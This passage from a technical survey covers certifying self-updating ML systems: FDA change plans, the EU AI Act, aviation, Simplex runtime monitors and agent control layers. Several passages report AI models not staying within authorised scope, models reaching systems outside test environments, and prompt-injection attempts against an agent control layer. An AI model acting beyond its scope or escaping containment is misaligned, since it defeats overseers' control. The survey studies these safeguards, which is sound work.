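- The description of modifications lists each planned change. The FDA wants only a few, and each must be specific enough to test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
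- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the effect of all of them together.

In effect, the FDA approves a list of allowed changes and the tests they must pass, and the manufacturer runs those tests on every new version. A change that the plan allows can still fail its tests, in which case the manufacturer has to record the failure and abandon the change. With a certified box of weights, by contrast, a proof covers every network inside the box.

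The FDA uses invented devices to illustrate the limits of a plan. In the table, sensitivity means the share of real cases that a device detects.

| Device | Allowed under the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Fewer false alarms, with sensitivity close to the original's | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications | A thermal camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
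| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients with too little data before | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung as well |

The intensive-care alarm is the most relevant example for self-improving systems. The manufacturer retrained the model to raise its sensitivity. Sensitivity didn't change, but the manufacturer noticed that the model could now predict instability in advance. The plan permitted this kind of update but contained no test for the new ability, so the manufacturer has to apply again before claiming it. In the ventilator example, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer couldn't follow the agreed test procedure.

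A similar plan for the delivery van could cover the Monday retraining if the sensors stayed the same and the regulator had agreed to the tests. Adding a camera or a trailer would probably require a new application.

Several of the FDA's rules address problems that arise over many updates. The agency recommends that manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version, to guard against gradual decline over many small updates. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one, called the predicate. As a similar safeguard, the statute allows only the version from before the planned changes to serve as a predicate, until the FDA clears a changed version in a later application. The FDA also wants manufacturers to keep test data out of the training process, and generally to collect it at different sites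 from the training data.

When a version fails, the manufacturer may retest it after tracing the failure to something unrelated to the plan. This rule could weaken the gate. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of two independent tests is $1-0.95^2$, or about 9.8%. Repeat testing is therefore safe only if the manufacturer investigates failures strictly.

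The FDA is also willing to consider devices that update themselves automatically, even continuously, and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on these updates. It asks manufacturers whether they have a plan for returning a device to an earlier version. Departing from an approved plan for changes to a device can make it illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize the product or seek a court order.

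Such plans are still fairly rare. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had one. More than half of those were in radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under a plan. The software, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. The updated version had to meet the original's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also checked that the update was not worse than the previous version for particular patient groups. Because this check used the previous version instead of a fixed target, results for a small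 group could still drift over several updates.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices can change through new prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails as well as new models. The agency is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, and may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), this monitoring may have to include the foundation model, the general-purpose model the device is built on. That would be useful when another company supplies that model and can change it.

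The discussion paper doesn't set policy. If the FDA relied more on monitoring, approval would depend less on evidence about one version. But post-market monitoring differs from runtime assurance because it mostly reveals errors after they have affected patients.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also lets a provider plan changes in advance. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the act's requirements. It has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 3(23), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

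Article 43(4) applies this rule to systems that keep learning after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. As with an FDA plan, the approval covers the initial version and a range of changes. But for many kinds of high-risk system, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, so the same company may define the range, judge whether it is acceptable and decide whether each update falls inside it.

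The act also requires something like a safety layer. Under Article 14, people overseeing a high-risk system must, where appropriate, be able to interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state. This requirement doesn't replace the conformity assessment, and the overseer may be a person rather than an automatic monitor.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as medical devices. The van would mostly fall outside the act's procedure, because the EU approves road vehicles and aircraft under separate laws.

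### Aviation: frozen models and safety layers

Aviation regulators have focused on fixed versions. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, limited its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models that finish learning before approval and do not change in service. In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which no longer changes in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing.

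Approval of a frozen model covers only that version. The supplier can still retrain the model on the ground, but the new version needs its own approval. Freezing the model therefore doesn't solve the problem of frequent updates, although it does let the supplier and the regulator control when a new version enters service.

The alternative to re-certifying every version is to approve a safety layer. Brat and Pai disagree with the ASTM standard about whether the function this layer monitors still needs the usual development checks. The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because the standard also says designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for poor design, and Brat and Pai point out that engineers find out whether a design is poor through those checks.

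They also recommend that engineers assure a safety layer to a level that matches the worst outcome it has to prevent, and never to a lower level than the system it monitors. The safety layer must keep working in the conditions that make the monitored system fail. A monitor for the van that used the same camera as the driving network would break this rule, since mud on the lens could make both fail.

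If a regulator followed these recommendations, the layer's approval could stay in place through the van's Monday updates. Each new network would still need some approval, though perhaps with less evidence than without a monitor. Brat and Pai's recommendations are preliminary and meant to inform the FAA and industry standards, so they aren't yet a rule that an operator could use. Brat and Pai also warn that runtime assurance leaves some questions about machine learning unanswered.

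### Keeping part of the safety case

Developers would need fewer full assessments if some of the evidence for an old version could count towards the new one. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York propose a way to do this with safety cases in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers explain that retraining currently requires a complete new assessment because even small changes to the training data can affect a model unpredictably.

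In their proposal, engineers first write the safety case and use its assumptions to decide what to monitor. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects when a child is speaking. Another example is a classifier that correctly identifies an object 87% of the time and meets it once every 10 hours of operation, so it makes about one mistake every 77 hours. If the object starts to appear every hour, the classifier will make a mistake about every 8 hours, even though it hasn't changed. A monitor that counts these encounters would show that the assumption behind the approval no longer holds.

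When a monitor raises an alarm, or the developers want to improve the model, people work out which parts of the safety case the change affects. They may not need to retrain the model. For example, the van's operator could respond to an unexpected problem with fog by keeping the van in the depot on foggy days. If retraining is necessary, Picardi and colleagues want engineers to choose a method that keeps as much of the safety case intact as possible.

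The idea comes from transfer learning, in which engineers keep some layers of a network fixed and retrain the others. Evidence about how they collected and labelled the old data would still be valid, but evidence about the network's behaviour is harder to reuse. Even if the early layers stay the same, the retrained ones can respond differently to the same signals, so engineers have to test or prove the whole network's behaviour again.

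Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for the partial assurance of models that learn incrementally, and they report no experiment measuring how much work their process would save. Under their proposal, each approval still applies to one version, although some of its evidence comes from an earlier one. The monitors mainly show when the approval needs review, and they may not have a fallback that can take over immediately.

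*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a prototype built for the US Navy that automates much of the decision to replace a system's weights. The prototype keeps one fairly stable set of weights and another that keeps learning. The learning set can replace the stable set only if it meets the safety and performance standards and the stable set either falls short of them or performs worse than the learning set. A human must also approve the replacement, unless the operator has switched that requirement off.

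The Navy hopes to use the system to track aircraft carrier decks, but the researchers tested it only on small images of rotated digits. Retraining helped when the images changed slowly but made little difference when they changed quickly. The live data had no labels, so the runtime monitor relied on confidence scores instead of measuring accuracy. The researchers left certification for future work.

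### Frontier AI: testing one release at a time

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually publish a system card with each major release that describes how the model was tested and what risks the tests revealed. This is re-certification by testing, and each approval applies to one version.

A plan like the FDA's would be difficult to write for frontier AI models. The FDA asks for a short list of specific changes, each with its own test, but a new frontier model may improve at many tasks at once and gain abilities that nobody planned. Under the FDA's rules, such an update would probably need a new application, as the intensive-care alarm did once it could predict instability. Frontier developers, by contrast, largely choose their own tests and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough.

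These tests can stop a major release despite the commercial cost. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The case is weak evidence about the tests' false acceptance rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many unsafe versions would have passed them. Withholding a model from the public also doesn't determine whether staff may use it internally.

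OpenAI has also relied on a safety layer. In July 2026, the company said it had restored a model it had paused, this time monitoring the model's sequences of actions, which could catch harm that builds up over several steps. This is a form of runtime assurance, but it lacks the guarantee of a Simplex design, and the account comes from OpenAI itself.

### Approval before and during training

A check before release comes too late for a model that can already act during training or testing. The incidents of summer 2026, in which models reached systems outside their test environments, show that developers can't assume that containment will hold during testing.

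In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a safety case would cover versions that don't exist yet, so the developer could not support it with tests of the finished model. The developer would have to argue from tests of earlier versions, limits on what the model can reach during training, and monitors that can stop the run. The approval would apply to a series of versions together with the safety layer around them. If the model gained an unexpected ability during the run, the developer would have to check whether the argument still held, much as Picardi and colleagues propose for a deployed system.

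Dario Amodei proposed in the same month that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could start examining a model before its training ended, which would save time compared with an outside review that begins just before release. They could also see models that are never released. But access alone doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a release or a training run. Without that power, they would only supply evidence for the developer's decision.

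### Annual audits and frequent releases

Illinois's SB 315 is slower, with annual audits. A developer releasing models at Anthropic's recent intervals of 21 and 48 days would release between 7 and 17 sets of models between audits, not counting internal versions. A fault that appeared just after an audit could remain in deployed models for almost a year before the next audit.

An annual audit is a poor way to approve individual versions, but it can check the process that approves them. An auditor could sample the year's releases and check whether the developer ran the tests it promised, whether anyone changed the pass marks afterwards, and what happened to the models that failed. The FDA combines both kinds of check, since it can refuse a change control plan when a manufacturer's quality system is inadequate. A frontier developer would still need an approval step that keeps up with its releases,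 or a safety layer that does not depend on the version.

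## Designs that use both certificates and runtime monitors

Engineers can also combine an approval step with a safety layer. These designs differ mainly in whether engineers certify the previous version, the current version, or only the safety layer.

### The last certified version as fallback

The van's simplest fallback brakes in a straight line, which interrupts the delivery. If last week's network has a certificate, it can serve as the fallback instead, so the delivery can continue. The new network can then start controlling the van on Monday under a monitor, while the verifier is still checking it.

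Suppose the week 12 network is certified for dry roads and speeds up to 50 km/h, and each verification takes up to five days. The week 13 network has a fault that nobody has noticed.

| Day | Event | Network in charge | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Monday) | Week 13 network arrives, verification starts | Week 13, monitored | Week 12 |
| 3 (Thursday) | Verifier finds a counterexample | Week 12 | Braking |
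| 7 (Monday) | Week 14 network arrives, verification starts | Week 14, monitored | Week 12 |
| 12 (Saturday) | Verifier completes the certificate | Week 14 | Braking |
| 14 (Monday) | Week 15 network arrives, verification starts | Week 15, monitored | Week 14 |

The counterexample might be a van travelling at 45 km/h with an obstacle 16.5 m ahead. The week 13 network holds its speed, although the control envelope allows this only when the gap is more than about 16.9 m. The fault causes no accident between Monday and Thursday because, at 45 km/h, the monitor hands over to the week 12 network as soon as the gap falls below 17.4 m, and that network brakes in time.

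An operator who waited for certificates would have used the week 12 network until day 12. With this design, newer networks drive on eight of those twelve days. On three of those eight days, the newer network is the faulty one, and safety depends entirely on the monitor and the fallback.

The old network is a valid fallback only from states that its own certificate covers. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, require that a fallback never leave its recoverable region $R$. If $F(s,u)$ is the state that follows $s$ after command $u$, the week 12 network must therefore satisfy

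$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; F\big(s, f(s;\theta_{12})\big) \in R.$$

A rule about single moments, such as "the network brakes whenever an obstacle is within 10 m", does not establish this. At 50 km/h the van needs 19.3 m to stop. If the monitor handed over control 10 m from an obstacle, the van would crash even though the week 12 network satisfied its certificate. The certificate has to show that the network stays within an envelope like the one for stopping distances and never takes the van above 50 km/h.

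The monitor also has to keep the new network inside the old one's domain. At full throttle the van gains about 0.7 km/h in a tenth of a second, so the monitor must switch at about 49.3 km/h. If the engineers trained the week 13 network for a road with a 70 km/h limit, the week 12 network cannot serve as its backup there. The stored plans in Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex have a similar restriction, since each is safe only from the state for which the decision module checked it.

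If several certificates in a row fail, the fallback also becomes outdated as the roads change. After ten failures, the van would be relying on a network trained without the last ten weeks of data. For software agents, the handover itself is doubtful, because an old version that takes over halfway through a task inherits files, notes and promises to customers that the new version made, and its certificate is unlikely to cover them.

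### Monitoring the certificate's assumptions

The van's dry-road certificate also stops applying when it rains, even without an update. If a monitor detects the rain, the van can switch to a fallback while the engineers start a proof for a wider range of conditions.

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, tested part of this design on a one-tenth-scale vehicle that followed a race track by camera. Its network turned each image into a point to steer towards. Verification tools couldn't handle the whole network, so Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the image-processing ones. They recorded the smallest and largest value of every signal entering those layers, added a margin, and used the resulting ranges as the certified domain. When the vehicle later produced a signal outside its range, they widened the range to include it.

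The old proof often covers the larger box too. For each layer, it gives a range of values known to lead to a safe output. If the values computed from the new inputs still fall within the old range after two layers, the rest of the proof applies unchanged. In the paper's small example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the old proof allows a unit in the second layer any value from 0 to 12. When the inputs may rise to 1.1, interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 12.4 for this unit, which is too high. An exact calculation for these two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the property still holds.

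Another shortcut uses a limit on how much the output can change when the input changes. Suppose the old proof showed that the output stays between 1 and 8, the requirement is −10 to 10, and the output changes by at most 100 times the change in the input. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can move by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. The verifier doesn't need to examine the network again.

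In four tests, extending the domain took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original verification time. When the network was also fine-tuned, three of the four proofs took less than 9% of the original time, and the fourth, which was quick originally, took 38%. The fine-tuning figures count only the slowest of several parts that can run in parallel. In the worst case, none of the earlier proof can be reused and the verifier has to start again.

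Cheng and Yan's monitor only recorded unfamiliar inputs and did not hand control to a fallback. Wei and Liu require a successful check before the system uses the network's output. They verify the network on a small domain around the current inputs and repeat this as the inputs drift. If a check fails, the process stops so that the network can be repaired, but they leave the repair method to future work.

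For the network that predicts a person's movements, reusing earlier results cut each check from 11.2 to 1.4 seconds without loss of coverage. For an image classifier whose input gradually darkened, it cut a check from 64 to 37 seconds. A van at 36 km/h travels about 370 m in 37 seconds. The savings also shrink when the inputs change faster, which is when a quick answer matters most. A van would therefore have to run on its fallback for most of the time a proof takes.

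That fallback has to work in the conditions where the certificate no longer applies. Suppose the brakes slow the van by 5 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a wet one. From 10.2 m/s, the van then needs 17.3 m to stop instead of 10.4 m, so the handover distance rises from 11.4 m to about 18.4 m. If the operator proved the fallback safe only on dry roads, detecting the rain correctly would not make the van safe. The engineers must prove the fallback safe in a wider range of conditions than the network, or make the monitor switch before the road is wet.

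The property may need to change along with the domain. Cheng and Yan keep the set of safe outputs fixed when they enlarge the box, but in the rain the van's envelope has to use the weaker braking figure. A new proof that used the old figure would be valid, but it would certify the wrong requirement.

Some assumptions are also hard to monitor. Zheng and colleagues point out that a verified property may depend on physical quantities that no sensor measures, on future behaviour, or on checks too slow to run during operation. The van can detect rain with a cheap sensor, but it can measure how well its brakes work only when it uses them.

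### A safety layer proved once

The operator can instead certify the safety layer but not the learner. The van's Simplex monitor works this way. Deepak Soni's *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (July 2026) applies the idea to software agents in the open-source system Antahkarana.

An agent in this system can propose any action but cannot carry it out directly. A control layer scores the action's risk and decides whether to allow it. If the action is allowed, the control layer issues a permission token, a signed code that works once and only for that action. The tools that send emails or change files reject requests without a matching token. In the earlier airline example, a token for cancelling one flight could not be used to cancel another.

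Soni checked this arrangement on a simplified model with 291 reachable states. A program visited every state and confirmed three invariants, meaning rules that must hold in all of them:

- no action happens without a matching, unexpired token;
- an agent does nothing after a supervisor has paused or stopped it;
- nobody can use a token twice.

Soni also gave the program three deliberately broken models to show that it could detect violations. It found a violation in each, in 4, 8 and 5 steps. Recorded runs of the real software must also fit the model, so that the model continues to match the software.

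The system then went through six more releases, which added long-term memory, parallel agents and other abilities. Soni reports that the original safety rules held unchanged in each release, while the test suite grew from 122 to 563 tests. One release added three abilities without needing a new invariant. The design's main advantage for a self-improving system is that the learner can change without invalidating the proof about tokens.

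The system may also tighten its own safety policy once the stricter rule has passed a fixed set of tests, but it needs human approval to loosen a rule. A program compares the old and new policies to determine whether a change is stricter or looser, so the proposer cannot mislabel it. In a demonstration, after several near misses, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59.

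This rule prevents the system from gradually removing its own safeguards, but it can make the system less useful. After ten cuts in the same proportion, the threshold would be about 0.04, and almost every action would trigger a notification. People would then have to approve looser rules regularly, so human review would again be a bottleneck. Stricter rules also aren't always safer, since they can stop an agent halfway through a rebooking.

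The proof covers how the system issues and uses tokens, but not the learned component that scores risk. If that component gives a harmful action a low score, the control layer issues a token and every invariant still holds. The proof shows that nothing bypasses the control layer in the system as modelled, but the evidence on whether the control layer makes good decisions comes from tests.

In one test, the system blocked all 432 attempts to make an agent act on instructions hidden in its input. Even if the attempts were a random sample of attacks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.7%, and real attackers adapt to the defence. Monitors in the live system check only a sample of events. Soni, the sole author, wrote the system, its rules and its tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. An open challenge for outside attackers had not finished when the paper appeared.

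A later release lets the system improve its own abilities through a gate that accepts only verified gains. Soni checked the gate's rules on all 72 possible inputs of another simplified model. The gate rejected a candidate that had only become more confident. A small model's accuracy rose from 20% to 70%, but these figures come from one run on particular models.

### Authority that depends on evidence

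The designs so far treat a version as either certified or uncertified. An operator could instead give a new version more freedom as evidence about it accumulates. A van whose network has passed its tests but has no certificate might drive at up to 20 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in about 3 m. A certificate for speeds up to 30 km/h would raise the limit to 30 km/h, and one for the full domain would raise it to 50 km/h.

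Zheng and colleagues' research agenda describes this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller may be very capable, but its authority over the vehicle lasts only as long as evidence supports it. Verification supplies the conditions that must hold. Testing shows where the controller tends to fail and helps engineers set the monitor's thresholds, although a threshold found this way is not a guarantee. As uncertainty grows, the monitor can narrow the operating limits, then block individual actions, and finally hand over to a verified controller.

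The agenda also proposes a way to limit the work after an update. If the new component still meets the same contracts with neighbouring components, engineers need to recheck only those contracts. If the update changes what the components exchange, several claims may lapse at once. These are proposals, and Zheng and colleagues leave open how to combine proofs, test results and field data into one claim about the whole system.

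Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define authority more concretely for agents based on language models, as a level of autonomy, a list of permitted actions and tools, and the longest time the agent may work before a checkpoint. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot may not enter it, and a dim corridor lowers its speed limit.

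In this scheme, the robot's authority depends on current conditions and on updates to its model. An update leaves the structure of the contracts unchanged, but engineers have to use fresh runs to re-estimate the probability that each contract holds. Bensalem and colleagues want the guarantees to weaken gradually before re-certification, in proportion to how far the system has moved from its assumptions. They concede that nobody yet has a suitable measure of that distance for language models.

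Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex adds retraining. While the fallback drives, the network continues to propose commands, but the vehicle does not execute them. A simulation works out what each command would have done, and the system retrains the network with a heavy penalty for commands that would have taken the vehicle outside the recoverable region.

Control returns to the network once the vehicle is far enough from the switching boundary. In some of the experiments, the system instead simulated the retrained network for several steps and returned control if the network would not trigger another switch. The monitor remains active afterwards, so according to Phan and colleagues, safety does not depend on the exact rule for returning control.

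The researchers tested the design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 retraining updates. They then compared versions of the network by running each without the monitor from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | 20,000 updates | 50,000 updates | 71,000 updates |
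|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 79 | 43 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 49 | 50 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 872 | 907 | 970 |

Retraining helped more than ordinary training on three million extra samples did, probably because it concentrated on situations the rover had met. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing. Eight failures in 1,000 runs would also still be far too many for a rover without a monitor.

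The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback switches the pump off, the strongest action available, because no controller can remove insulin once the patient has received it. A deliberately undertrained network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, but in none after retraining.

In a further experiment, on balancing a pendulum, Phan and colleagues showed that a monitor can hide a network's faults from the training process. They trained some networks on the fallback's corrections instead of the networks' own bad commands. These networks proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, while networks that were penalized for bad commands proposed none. An operator who retrains the van on monitored driving therefore has to record the commands the network proposed as well as what the van did. By contrast,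 *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) recommends training on the fallback's actions while the fallback is in control, because this needs no simulation.

Neural Simplex returns control to a retrained network without a certificate. Certifying every intermediate version would be impractical, since 71,000 proofs at one minute each would take 49 days. An operator could let the retrained network control the system within narrow limits under the monitor, and widen those limits only after the verifier certifies a finished version.

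Retraining against a monitor can also increase the risk from errors in the monitor's switching boundary. The rover's network lost reward for triggering the monitor and for being far from the target, which favored paths that passed as close to the boundary as possible. This makes driving more efficient if the boundary is correct, but if it is slightly wrong, the network may learn to spend more of its time where the error matters.

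### Which hazards remain

The table compares protection against five hazards. The last column assumes engineers both certify the learner and run a monitor with a fallback.

| Hazard | Certificate alone | Monitor and fallback alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad update | Verifier rejects it if it breaks the certified property | Fallback takes over while the state is recoverable | Monitor contains the fault until the verifier finds it |
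| Unfamiliar input | No protection outside the certified domain | Protection if monitor and fallback still work there | Monitor detects the lapse and hands over, if the fallback works there |
| Wrong specification | No protection | No protection if the monitor's rule omits the hazard | No protection if both use the same rule |
| Wrong world model | No protection if the proof relies on the model | No protection if the switching rule relies on it | No protection if both rely on the same error |
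| Monitor bypassed | Certified property still holds | No protection | Certified property still holds, but new kinds of action are uncovered |

The combination helps most with bad updates, because the monitor and the verifier detect faults in different ways. It also helps if a software fault disables the monitor, because a network certified to stay within its envelope doesn't need the monitor to keep it there. A system that certifies only its safety layer, like Soni's, lacks this second protection, because its certificate doesn't cover actions that bypass that layer.

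If the certificate and the monitor share a wrong specification, neither can reveal the error. The van's envelope assumes that obstacles stand still. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s while the van drives towards it at the same speed. The monitor brakes fully only when the gap falls to 11.4 m. The van needs about 10 m and two seconds to stop, but the car covers 20 m in that time, so they collide even though the network's certificate is valid and the monitor followed its rule.

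A wrong world model has the same effect. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from a vehicle's list of recognised objects. Later reasoning can then be formally correct about a scene that doesn't match the street. A monitor that reads the same list won't detect the pedestrian either.

Shared assumptions also make the combined risk much larger than it may appear. Suppose the certificate and the monitor each use a braking figure that is wrong for one van in 100. Both figures are wrong for one van in 10,000 if the errors are independent, but for one van in 100 if the engineers copied both figures from the same data sheet.

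Language models can introduce the same dependence. Bensalem and colleagues warn that when several safety layers rely on one model, a single hostile prompt or systematic error may make them all fail at once. They suggest giving the physical layer its own model of motion and using different language models elsewhere, but note that leading models share much of their training data.

Independent measurements can expose some of these errors. A brake test in the depot each morning would show that the braking figure in the data sheet is too high. A separate radar could detect a pedestrian whom the camera missed. A hazard that everyone left out of the specification is harder to find, because nobody knows what to measure. Engineers may discover it only after a near miss or an accident.
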